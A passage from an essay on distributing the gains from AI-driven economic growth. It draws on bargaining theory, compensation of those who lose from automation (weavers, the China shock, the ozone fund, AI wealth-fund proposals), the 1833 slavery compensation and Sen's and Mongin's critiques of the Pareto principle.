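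Each side also has reason to overstate how well it would do without a deal. Fearon notes that negotiators rarely know the least that the other side would accept, which makes bluffing worthwhile. In the model above, A could raise its share of 1,000 from 57 to 75 per cent by convincing B that both would grow 500-fold without an agreement, whether or not this was true. B might call the bluff, and both could then lose years of growth. Fearon suggests that his theory may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than accounts that look only at enforcement.

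Dividing the resources that AI could open up would be an extreme case, because parts of the division might be permanent, such as the ownership of other planets, and the benefit of better terms would then last indefinitely. Drexler's far-sighted decision-maker, who considers the whole expansion rather than just the next doubling, has less reason to seize resources but may have more reason to bargain hard over how they are divided.

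### Alice, Bob and the one-year wait

Nora Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, acknowledges that trade tends to reward people in proportion to what they already have, so the rich get richer. In her example, Alice starts with two units of resources, Bob starts with one, and everyone's resources double each year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but he gets everything she gets one year later. Ammann suggests that this kind of inequality may be acceptable if everyone is securely on such a path and growth continues through many orders of magnitude.

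Any ratio of wealth can be expressed as a delay in this way. If Bob has a ninth of what Alice has, and both grow at the usual 3.5 per cent a year, he is 64 years behind her and may not live to have what she has now. If both double their resources every year, he is just over three years behind. A wait of three years is much better than one of 64 for the goods that matter most to a poor person, such as medicine, a safe house or enough to eat.

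The same reasoning makes it less tempting to hold out for a larger share, because delay sacrifices so much growth. Suppose that neither side can grow without an agreement, and that everything doubles yearly once they reach one. If A refuses 40 per cent and wins 60 per cent a year later, the total will be only half as large as it would have been, so A's share will equal 30 per cent of the total without the delay. A will be poorer at every later date than if it had accepted 40 per cent at once. Holding out for 60 per cent leaves A better off only if the other side gives in within seven months.

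However, this holds only while growth continues. Suppose the resources within reach run out after ten years, when Alice has 2,048 units and Bob has 1,024. Bob then never reaches 2,048, so a one-year wait becomes a permanent difference, and a negotiator who cares mainly about the centuries after growth ends has good reason to hold out again. The example also doesn't suit goods that exist only once. If the lakeshore plot is for sale in the fifth year, Alice can outbid Bob, and when he can afford the price she paid a year later, the plot is no longer for sale.

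Fast growth also widens the wealth gap that a short delay causes. At 3.5 per cent a year, someone who starts a year late is about 3 per cent poorer at any later date than if they had started on time. If wealth doubles every year, they are 50 per cent poorer. So faster growth shortens Bob's wait, but it also increases what Alice gains by starting early and claiming unowned resources before he arrives.

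The example also assumes that Alice's one-year lead doesn't help her grow faster or slow Bob down. If her resources double every 11 months and his every 12, she has nearly four times as much as he does after ten years and about seven times as much after 20. Or she might use her lead to lock in her advantage by buying up his suppliers, writing the rules of trade or building weapons he can't yet match.

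Ammann expects turning points in AI progress that could increasingly favour whoever is ahead, and says her hopeful scenario fails if anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose their will on everyone else. She thinks such an advantage would be very hard to obtain in a world with secure computers and good defences. So the reassurance in the example comes mostly from those defences. Without them, Bob has to rely on Alice's promise not to exploit her lead. As the political scientist Dustin Tingley points out, an actor who expects to grow stronger can't make such a promise credible, and the more the other side values the future, the more reason it has to choose conflict now.

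Bob might instead ask for an agreement, before the growth begins, that fixes his share of whatever exists when it ends. This would protect him if he arrived late, as long as Alice kept to it. But because the terms would be permanent, Fearon's reasoning implies that both would have a strong motive to hold out for better ones. Alice and Bob could more easily agree on a division that lasted only until the next doubling. They would then face a new contest at every doubling, though, and as in the earlier model, growing richer would not make a grab less tempting.

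## People who lose and whether they are compensated

Alice and Bob disagree about shares, but both end up richer. Growth alone doesn't guarantee that everyone will. Suppose a society has 100 units of resources, and one group earns 10 of them by doing work that a new machine then does using almost no resources. The group loses all 10 units while the total rises. The table shows what share of the new total it would take to restore them. The last column shows the same for a group that held 60 units, roughly labour's share of national income in the United States.

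| Growth factor | New total | Cost if the losers held 10 | Cost if the losers held 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 6.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 200 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% |

If output doubles, the winners go from 90 units to 200 and would still have 190 after paying the smaller group 10. After a thousandfold expansion, the same payment would take one of every 10,000 units they have. Until they pay, the change passes the compensation test but isn't a Pareto improvement.

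Nothing in the arithmetic requires the winners to compensate the displaced group. Under Nash's rule, B did well out of growth when A couldn't grow without B's consent. Here the growth goes ahead without the displaced group's consent, so nobody has to bargain with that group.

### Britain's weavers and America's factory towns

The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years wages grew faster than output, so workers as a class eventually shared in the gains, but many of those who had lost their trade were dead by then. Britain had about 240,000 hand-loom cotton weavers in the 1820s and about 40,000 by 1850, and their weekly earnings had fallen by more than half in the first decades of the century.

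Weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808, and the House of Commons refused. In 1812, Parliament made it a capital offence to break stocking frames, the knitting machines that the Luddites were attacking. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) calls Luddism a rational response from workers who lose from automation and receive too little compensation.

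Two centuries later, the United States had a welfare state and, since 1962, a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports. Economists estimate that a surge in Chinese imports, known as the "China shock", eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. The country as a whole probably still gained, because imports became cheaper. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) estimate that the shock raised overall welfare by about 0.2 per cent.

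In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition, and measured how much of the lost income public payments replaced. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, annual household wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Government transfers rose by about $58 per person, roughly a tenth as much. Disability benefits accounted for about $8 of the increase and Trade Adjustment Assistance for 23 cents.

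The programme seems to have worked for those it reached. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient officials with those whose applications went to strict ones, and found that assistance raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. But it reached very few people, and Congress let the programme's authority to accept new applicants lapse in July 2022.

In later work, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found harms beyond lost wages. Areas exposed to Chinese competition also had fewer marriages and more deaths among young men. Cash compensation might not have prevented either. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that if people depend on work for a sense of meaning, subsidising jobs may do more for them than giving them money.

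Drexler concedes in the last footnote of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that his argument sets aside the harms of such disruption. That is a reasonable limit for an essay about the incentives of rival powers. But his definition of a Paretotopian outcome requires that almost nobody be worse off, and he compares only the beginning and the end of the expansion. That comparison misses losses to people who live out their lives during the expansion, as a weaver who was 40 in 1810 would have during the Industrial Revolution.

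### The ozone fund

Winners sometimes compensate losers. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the country's benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancers, and its costs at $21 billion. China and India stayed out. They had done little to cause the damage, and the substitutes would make refrigerators more expensive just as their citizens were starting to buy them.

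In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' additional costs of complying. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with a further $80 million if China and India joined. Both did, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

Besides providing money, the treaty encouraged poorer countries to join by giving them ten more years to comply and by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. China and India had bargaining power that the weavers lacked. The rich countries needed their consent because the two could have built their own industries around the old chemicals and undone much of what everyone else had achieved.

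The fund's design also made the promise easier to believe. It pays for particular projects, such as converting a refrigerator factory, so a country doesn't have to give up its chemicals first and hope for a reward years later. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the spending.

### Not knowing who will lose

Even a reform that would benefit most voters can fail to win a majority. In *Resistance to Reform* (1991), Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik describe a reform that would give 51 of 100 voters $5 each and cost the other 49 $1 each. If everyone knew which group they were in, it would pass by 51 votes to 49.

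Now suppose that 49 of the winners know they will win, and the other 51 voters know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of the 51 then expects to lose about 76 cents, so all of them vote against the reform. If a dictator imposed it, all 51 winners would find that they had gained and would vote to keep it.

Promising to compensate the losers may not save the reform. The 49 sure winners could promise $1 to everyone who turns out to lose. This would cost each of them $1, leaving them $4 ahead, and nobody would be worse off. But after the reform, the winners are a majority of 51 and can vote to stop the payments. If the uncertain voters foresee this, they will reject the reform.

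This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have the power and motive to break it. Bob faced this kind of problem when he had to rely on Alice not to exploit her lead.

### Promises that a later government can break

In a 1998 lecture, *The Private Uses of Public Interests*, Stiglitz, who had advised President Clinton, described how proposals that would have harmed almost nobody still failed. One of his explanations is that a government can't bind its successors. For example, farmers who get cheap water from a public dam might sensibly refuse to trade it for a larger sum in cash. Few voters notice cheap water, but the cash would appear in the budget every year, where a later government could cut it.

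*Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) examines why political bargains to compensate losers can fail. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. If politics worked that way, the winners from any worthwhile change would pay the losers to accept it. But courts enforce ordinary contracts, while no outside authority can enforce a deal with whoever holds political power. A king who blocks railways because he fears that growth will weaken him could in principle accept a pension for stepping aside, but after giving up power he couldn't make anyone pay it. If he kept his throne and promised not to seize the profits, nobody could hold him to that promise.

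Compensation is more reliable if the losers get it before they give anything up, as with the ozone fund, or if they keep enough power to punish a broken promise. Workers have long had some of this power because they were needed as labour and as soldiers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that the advanced economies built their welfare states to prevent revolution. If AI and robots could do the work and the fighting, he writes, elites would have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

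Korinek and Stiglitz raise a similar worry about timing. Innovators may promise to support workers once they themselves are rich enough, then keep saying they aren't there yet. Each innovator has little reason to act alone, since one company's taxes barely affect whether the public turns against the whole industry. As a result, innovators might all be better off with a tax even though each lobbies against it.

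### When automation could benefit everyone

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, the winners would now owe the losers a payout. On this view, compensation makes up for a missing insurance market rather than being charity. That market doesn't exist because nobody can write a contract about a technology that nobody has imagined. By the time people can imagine it, the premium is already high, as it would be for a programmer who tried to insure her salary against AI today.

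Without that insurance, the outcome depends on what redistribution costs. If it costs nothing, more output can always make everyone better off. In practice, taxes discourage some activity and governments lose some of the money they collect. Suppose one group loses 10 units, and half of what is taken from the winners is lost before it reaches that group. Full compensation then costs the winners 20 units. If total output has grown from 100 to 105, the winners have gained only 15, so they can't compensate the losers in full without ending up worse off than they began. If the total rises above 110, the winners have gained more than 20 and can pay full compensation while keeping some of their gain.

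Rapid growth therefore makes compensation less of a burden and leaves room for waste. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that in the long run much of the gain may go to owners of things in fixed supply, such as land, which a government can tax without reducing how much of it there is. They concede that strict Pareto improvements are very hard to find if we count every individual, since even an entrepreneur whose rival has a better idea loses. They recommend judging policies by their effect on broad groups and using a safety net to protect individuals who lose.

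The alternative to paying displaced workers is to develop technology that doesn't displace them. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) finds that the benefits of steering innovation this way rise at first as labour loses value. Beyond a threshold they fall, because protecting the few tasks left for people helps little, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

### What the next few years might cost

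Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a blog post by an economist, estimates how large the payments would have to be after ten years. It assumes that without AI, output per person would grow by 2 per cent a year and labour would keep 60 per cent of it. Each row below gives the transfer that would leave workers as a whole with the income they would have had without AI.

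| View of AI | Annual growth | Labour's share after ten years | Transfer needed, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaces some work, adds little output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| Also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| Displaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

Unlike in the table at the start of this section, the fastest growth here needs the largest transfer, because the losses grow along with the total. If labour's share then stopped falling and growth continued at the same rate, workers would catch up within about three more years without any transfer. Compensation is expensive early on, when machines have replaced people but the economy hasn't yet grown much.

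A transfer of 5.3 per cent of GDP is large, but federal payroll taxes alone raise about 6 per cent. The post suggests replacing those taxes with a consumption tax, which would also fall on people who live off their wealth.

Even if AI leaves workers' average earnings unchanged, it can make many of them poorer. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030 without assigning probabilities to its scenarios. In the most extreme one, GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Together, these figures imply that labour as a whole earns only about 1 per cent less than it would have without AI. But compared with the path without AI, wages are 11.5 per cent lower in management, professional, sales and office jobs and 34 per cent higher in all other occupations. Nearly one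 in five workers in the first group is unemployed.

In that scenario, an electrician could compensate an accountant and still be better off, though no existing tax is designed to make that transfer. The model probably understates the accountant's loss, because anyone in it who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage of the new one. It also leaves out robots, which might eventually compete with the electrician.

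The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports no evidence, as of July 2026, that AI has widely disrupted the labour market.

### People who own nothing

If machines eventually do all the work, all income will come from owning things. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, asks who would then have an income. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent own no stocks. Real estate, usually their own home, makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of the population. A cheap house isn't used to build computers or robots, so its owner would gain little from a boom in those industries.

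Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They expect such a tax to be hard to collect because robot factories could go almost anywhere, while today's factories need skilled workers nearby. Suppose two countries hold equal amounts of capital and one raises its tax, so investors put all new money into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if the return is 5 per cent a year, or after one year if it is 100 per cent.

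Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share would fall to nothing only if people were worse than machines at every task, relative to cost, or if capital kept earning enough to attract new savings however much of it there was. He considers these cases extreme and thinks it more plausible that capital's share would rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stay there. As long as people still work alongside machines, a tax on capital would hurt the workers it was supposed to help, because it would mean fewer machines and lower wages.

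Albrecht's objection is strongest during the transition, when compensation is also most urgent, but it applies to only one kind of tax. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that in a fully automated economy, a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would discourage neither saving nor spending. They prefer to tax capital because they also want to prevent ownership from becoming concentrated. Someone who only wants to make sure that nobody loses can settle for the consumption tax.

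The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, makes much the same distinction. He doesn't mind if someone else owns galaxies, and he thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort in a world that rich, but he doubts anyone could collect it. In his view, Trammell and Patel simply assume that humans stay in control of the machines and that property rights survive. If human labour and soldiers are both worthless, voters may have no power over whoever, or whatever, commands the robots.

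Trammell and Patel answer a version of this worry. They suggest that people could keep a say in government because even those the economy doesn't need can still do a great deal of damage. They hope a political system could recognise that power without anyone having to use it. Zvi endorses the reply that humans would lose their capacity for useful violence too. In any case, threats of sabotage are a poor foundation for a society in which almost nobody is supposed to be worse off. It would be safer to settle people's claims while their votes still count and others still need their work.

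Governments also have a practical reason to start early. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that rich countries' tax revenue, which now comes mostly from labour income, may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

### What governments have adopted and what is only proposed

The United States has already adopted a scheme that gives people capital, although not as compensation for AI. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. The programme had passed $9 billion by 1 December, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026) reports that SpaceX and Elon Musk will add two shares of stock to every active account. A founder of Anthropic also plans a large gift, according to Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026).

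Because the accounts belong to individual children, a later government would find them harder to take back than an annual benefit. If the value of stocks grew a thousandfold, $1,000 would become $1 million. But an accountant who loses her job in 2028 gets nothing from an account that belongs to someone else's child.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger scheme in Congress on 18 June, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. The fund could never sell the stock, but could pay out 5 per cent of its average value each year. Sanders expects this to provide about $1,000 a person at first. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* adds that some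 of the money could go to health care, education and housing.

According to Roll Call, the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the Congressional Research Service notes that companies might challenge it as unconstitutional. The idea is popular, though. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a survey in which 69% of respondents supported moving half of the companies' stock into a public fund. President Trump has also talked about giving the public a stake, but the White House had released no details by July.

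The strongest case for such a fund is that it doesn't require anyone to predict how large the boom will be. The value of the public's stake follows the value of the companies, whether they fail or grow a thousandfold. The public also receives the stock before the profits arrive, which deals with part of the commitment problem, though a later Congress could still spend the dividends on something else. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that putting the federal government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. For example, a government that relied on AI dividends might hesitate to restrain the companies that paid them.

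An equal dividend also pays everyone the same amount, however much they have lost. Someone who loses a $70,000 salary and receives $1,000 is still $69,000 short, while a neighbour who has lost nothing receives the same $1,000. This matters less as output grows. If output doubles, sharing 1 per cent of it equally gives each person 2 per cent of today's average income. If it grows a thousandfold, 1 per cent gives each person ten times today's average income. Universal payments could therefore protect nearly everyone late in the expansion, but in the first years the people who lose need targeted help, and Trade Adjustment Assistance shows how easily a targeted programme can fail to reach the people it is meant for.

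Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI companies. Its stated purpose is to reduce dependence on foreign AI, not to compensate people who lose from AI. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026), a member of the British Parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would share the wealth from AI. He compares today's opposition to data centres with the burning of London's first steam-powered mill, which many people blamed on millers who feared for their trade. In the United States, politicians as far apart as Sanders and the Republican governor of Texas have called for a halt to new data centres, so people who expect to lose may be slightly less powerless than the weavers were.

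OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that long-term income support may become necessary, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Neither proposal commits the company to pay.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that companies sign a contract to give away part of any profits above an extraordinary level, such as 1 per cent of world output. Signing early should be cheap, because hardly any company expects to earn so much. The arrangement resembles the insurance that Korinek and Stiglitz describe as missing.

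OpenAI's history suggests how such a promise might fare. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with everything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it abolished the cap in a restructuring that gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares. The public may end up with either more or less money as a result. But the cap would have mattered most if profits became enormous, and the company dropped it when such profits had begun to look possible.

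### Losers in other countries

All of these funds and accounts are national, and some of the largest losses may be abroad. For decades, poor countries have grown by importing machines and hiring cheap labour to run them. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working once machines no longer need the labour. Natural resources would be a poor substitute, since they earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in developing countries.

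A government can try to tax its own winners to compensate its own losers. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* points out that domestic policy can't make up for losses that fall on entire countries. Someone abroad would have to pay. The worldwide capital tax that Trammell and Patel want could raise the money, but they call hopes of international redistribution even more utopian than the tax.

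The ozone fund shows that rich countries will send money abroad when they need something in return. A country with minerals, energy or good sites for data centres might get similar terms for AI. Bangladesh earns most of its export income by sewing clothes. If robots sew them more cheaply elsewhere, it will lose its main source of foreign income and have little that rich countries need in return for compensation.

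## Compared with what, and preferred by whom

A garment worker in Bangladesh who loses her job to a robot is worse off than she is today. If her factory would have closed within a year anyway, the robot costs her at most a year's wages. And if she should never have been so poor, both comparisons use the wrong baseline.

People can only prefer a future over some alternative, and somebody has to decide who counts as "everyone". Both points matter for Drexler's proposal because much of its appeal is that a future everyone prefers seems to need no further defence.

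### Three baselines

Suppose Cleo has two sacks of grain and Ada proposes a plan that would leave Cleo with three. Without the plan, Cleo would have four, because a better plough is coming to the village anyway. She would already have five if Ada hadn't robbed her last winter. The plan therefore leaves Cleo one sack better off than she is today, one sack worse off than she would be without the plan, and two sacks short of what she would have now without the robbery.

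*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses today's holdings as its baseline. These are the easiest to observe, but a large expansion can make them a poor guide to whether to accept a plan. Suppose B holds 0.1 today, its holdings would grow 500-fold without any agreement, and a plan for a total of 1,000 offers it 20. The plan would make B 200 times as rich as it is today, but give it only 40 per cent of the 50 it could have by refusing.

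Comparing the plan with what would happen otherwise avoids that mistake. Marginal Revolution's estimates of what AI might cost workers did this, using what they would have earned without AI as the baseline. But nobody can observe what would have happened, so each side can exaggerate how well it would have done without the plan. This baseline also makes threats look like favours, because someone who hands his wallet to a robber is better off than if he had refused and been shot.

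A fair starting point deals with both the robber and Ada's theft. But people must first agree on what is fair and how far back to go in correcting old wrongs, and Drexler's approach was meant to let rivals cooperate without settling such questions.

Today's holdings also depend on the date used to measure them. If talks open in June, land that a state seized in May counts among its holdings, and its neighbour has to give something in exchange to get it back. A government that expects such talks has a reason to take what it can beforehand.

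### Paying the slave owners

In August 1833, the British Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act and agreed to pay slave owners £20 million for the loss of their "property". This was 40 per cent of the government's spending that year, according to Baker (2024), in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*. The enslaved people received nothing. The Act freed children under six at once, but required adults to work unpaid for their former owners for up to six more years, under a system called apprenticeship that lasted in the West Indies until 1 August 1838.

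The Act freed more than 800,000 people, so the owners received roughly £25 for each. The government borrowed the money, and British taxpayers finished repaying the debt only in 2015, according to a Treasury statement that the campaign group Tax Justice Network (2020) cites.

Compared with the situation in 1832, Britain's compensated abolition of slavery was close to a Pareto improvement. The enslaved gained their freedom, though late, and the owners received money for what they gave up. Taxpayers lost money, but many of them had campaigned for abolition and may have thought it worth the price. If Parliament had freed everyone without paying the owners, the owners would clearly have lost, and the reform would have failed the Pareto test. Using the status quo as the baseline therefore allowed people who had done a great wrong to demand payment for stopping.

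Compared with a world in which nobody owns anybody, the result is reversed. The owners had been taking other people's labour for generations and owed them compensation, so the £20 million went to the wrong side. Apprenticeship then compensated the owners a second time, with more labour from the people they had wronged.

The best defence of the status-quo baseline is that the parties can accept it. Nobody with the power to block a deal will sign one that leaves them worse off than they are now. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes the payment to slave owners as part of a compromise that helped to secure abolition. Further argument would have prolonged slavery for hundreds of thousands of people, so an abolitionist could vote for the payment while thinking it disgraceful.

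One reply is that enslaved people were actual parties too, and nobody asked for their consent. About 60,000 of them had rebelled in Jamaica in 1831–32, and Baker reports that news of the authorities' brutal response led to calls in the House of Commons for immediate emancipation. Enslaved people therefore had some power to disrupt slavery, but they were excluded from the negotiations, so "what the parties can accept" meant what people with influence in Parliament could accept.

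Abolition also may not have required paying the owners so much. Electoral reform had just removed many of the seats through which planters influenced Parliament, and more than 200 of the members elected in 1832 had pledged to support immediate abolition. The terms might also have been different under other ministers. Viscount Howick, a junior minister at the Colonial Office, dismissed the owners' claims and drew up his own scheme, but he resigned after a new Colonial Secretary took office.

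Even if the payment was necessary, that shows only that it was prudent, not that the owners had a right to the money or that the result was just. The same is true of Drexler's wish for policies that billionaires, the Communist Party of China and the United States military could all accept. A peaceful outcome may require their consent, but that has no bearing on whether they are entitled to what they hold.

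Growth would make such payments easier to afford, as it would with displaced workers. The £20 million was about 5 per cent of Britain's GDP, and in a much larger economy the government could easily have paid the people it freed as well. A rich enough society can buy off those who would block a reform and still compensate their victims, although the victims may reasonably object to any payment to the people who wronged them.

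### An efficient society can be a terrible one

The economist Amartya Sen made two criticisms of the Pareto standard that apply whatever the baseline. The simpler one, from his Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), is that the Pareto criterion, as a test of efficiency, "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues".

His research on famine shows how much that can leave out. Famines can happen with little or no fall in food production, as in Bengal in 1943, because some people's wages collapse and they can no longer buy food. Suppose the only way to feed the hungry in such a famine is to take grain from people who have plenty and would rather keep it. Any change that saved the hungry would then make somebody worse off by their own preferences, so the famine is Pareto-efficient. Since it is plainly also a moral disaster, efficiency can't be enough to make a society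 good.

Real famines usually involve waste, such as idle workers, so few are efficient in the strict sense. The argument only requires that an efficient famine be possible.

This criticism applies less to Drexler than to an economist who asks only for efficiency, because Drexler requires nearly everyone to gain. But people can be better off than they are today while existing injustices continue. If a dictatorship becomes a thousand times richer and doubles the rations of its political prisoners, everyone in the country may be better off than before, including the prisoners.

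### One book and two readers

Sen's other criticism is more surprising. Efficiency may not be enough, but it seems safe to say that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that this principle can conflict with even a very small amount of personal liberty. He assumed that a method for ranking social outcomes should meet these conditions:

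- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the method ranks it higher.
- At least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference decides the ranking.
- The method works whatever preferences people happen to have.
- The ranking never runs in a circle.

No method can meet all four. Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes, and two possible readers, whom he called Prude and Lewd.

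| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | Best | Worst |
| Prude reads it | Middle | Best |
| Lewd reads it | Worst | Middle |

Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more.

The choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it affects only what Prude reads. He would rather not read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Likewise, the choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it affects only what Lewd reads, and he wants to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks higher under one of its principles.

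An obvious way out is a contract in which Prude reads the book and Lewd promises not to. Both prefer this to what would happen if each did as he liked, so it resembles a moral trade. But somebody would have to check that Prude was reading the book and that Lewd wasn't borrowing a copy elsewhere. If an official imposed the arrangement because both men preferred it, she would be making Prude read a book he dislikes and forbidding Lewd to read one he wants to read.

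Other critics, including the philosopher Robert Nozick and the economist Robert Sugden, objected to Sen's account of liberty. On their view, liberty means controlling one's own choices, whatever anyone thinks of the results. Prude can choose not to read the book, and Lewd can choose to read it, without anyone ranking the outcomes. Sen accepts that control over one's choices matters, but denies that this removes the conflict, because both men would still have preferred Prude to read the book instead of Lewd.

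A similar problem arises for the political philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (List 2004) shows that this kind of freedom has nearly the same formal structure as Sen's minimal liberty and so leads to a version of the same paradox.

Sen himself argues that neither principle should always take priority. How to weigh them depends partly on people's political values as well as their desires. Lewd might want Prude to read the book and still believe that Prude's reading is none of his business. If so, society has no reason to act on that wish.

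The paradox depends on people caring about how others live, which they may well do in a richer world. Suppose two religious communities each want to keep their own schools, but would each give them up to see the other's closed. Both then prefer a future with neither set of schools to one with both. A plan based purely on their preferences would close all the schools, although each community would keep its own if it could decide for itself.

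### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Unanimity can also rest on a mistake. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin (2015) imagines a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and visitors to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect very little traffic, so the bridge would bring some convenience without disturbing their traditions. Mongin argues that their agreement carries no moral weight. He calls it spurious unanimity, meaning that people share a preference but not their reasons for it.

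Suppose the village is deciding whether to build a road to the city. Cleo wants her grandparents' religion to thrive, and Ada would be glad to see it fade. Cleo thinks the road will probably bring pilgrims, while Ada thinks it will probably take the young people away.

| | Cleo | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her if the religion thrives | +10 | −10 |
| Value to her if the religion fades | −10 | +10 |
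| Chance she gives to its thriving | 80% | 20% |
| Expected value of the road | +6 | +6 |

Both vote for the road, but a few years after it opens, one of them will be at +10 and the other at −10, and the loser will wish they had never built it. If they had agreed beforehand on any odds, their expected values would have added up to zero, so they could not both have expected to gain. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the darker example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

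Some economists therefore distinguish agreement before the outcome is known (ex ante) from agreement once it is known (ex post). When people estimate the odds differently, these economists disregard ex ante agreement and ask whether everyone would prefer the actual result. Mongin thinks they don't go far enough. Results are never final, since a road's effects continue for decades. He also believes agreement can be spurious even when everyone knows exactly what will happen. Suppose the bridge will certainly both destroy the old way of life and help the poor. Cynics support it because they want the old way of life gone and can tolerate helping the poor, while sentimentalists support it because they want to help the poor and can tolerate losing the old way of life. Mongin thinks an outside observer still can't rely on their agreement, because their reasons conflict.

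That last claim seems too strong. The cynics and the sentimentalists compromised knowing what the result would be. If their agreement didn't count, then neither would the bargain between Victoria and Paul, who each wanted something different from it and got it. The case against the road is stronger, because at least one of the two women must be wrong about it.

Even people who agree for the same reasons may be wrong together. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls, with say 10 per cent white, and put it back without showing the other. Both happen to draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each is 90 per cent sure that together they drew an odd number of white balls. An observer who hears both opinions can work out that each must have seen a white ball, so the number is two, which is even. If the two had told each other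 what they drew, they would have known this too. Governments with secret intelligence about their own AI projects are in a similar position, and an agreement between them means more if they first tell each other what they expect and why.

Spurious unanimity is a danger for Drexler's argument, since two rivals could both welcome an AI boom only because each expects to lead it. Large enough growth reduces this danger. In the earlier model, a party left with a tenth of the total was poorer than before if the total grew by half, but 200 times as rich if it grew a thousandfold. After growth that large, a rival that had wrongly expected to lead might still prefer the outcome to the present, as long as it remained safe and cared mainly about its own holdings.

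### Who has to agree

Drexler's definition refers to "a wide range of actors today", and his examples are mostly governments and powerful groups. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider a wider group. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If developing it carries some risk of destroying humanity, she shares that risk without having agreed to it. They argue that fairness requires that she and everyone else alive when the danger arises receive a share of the benefits if things go well.

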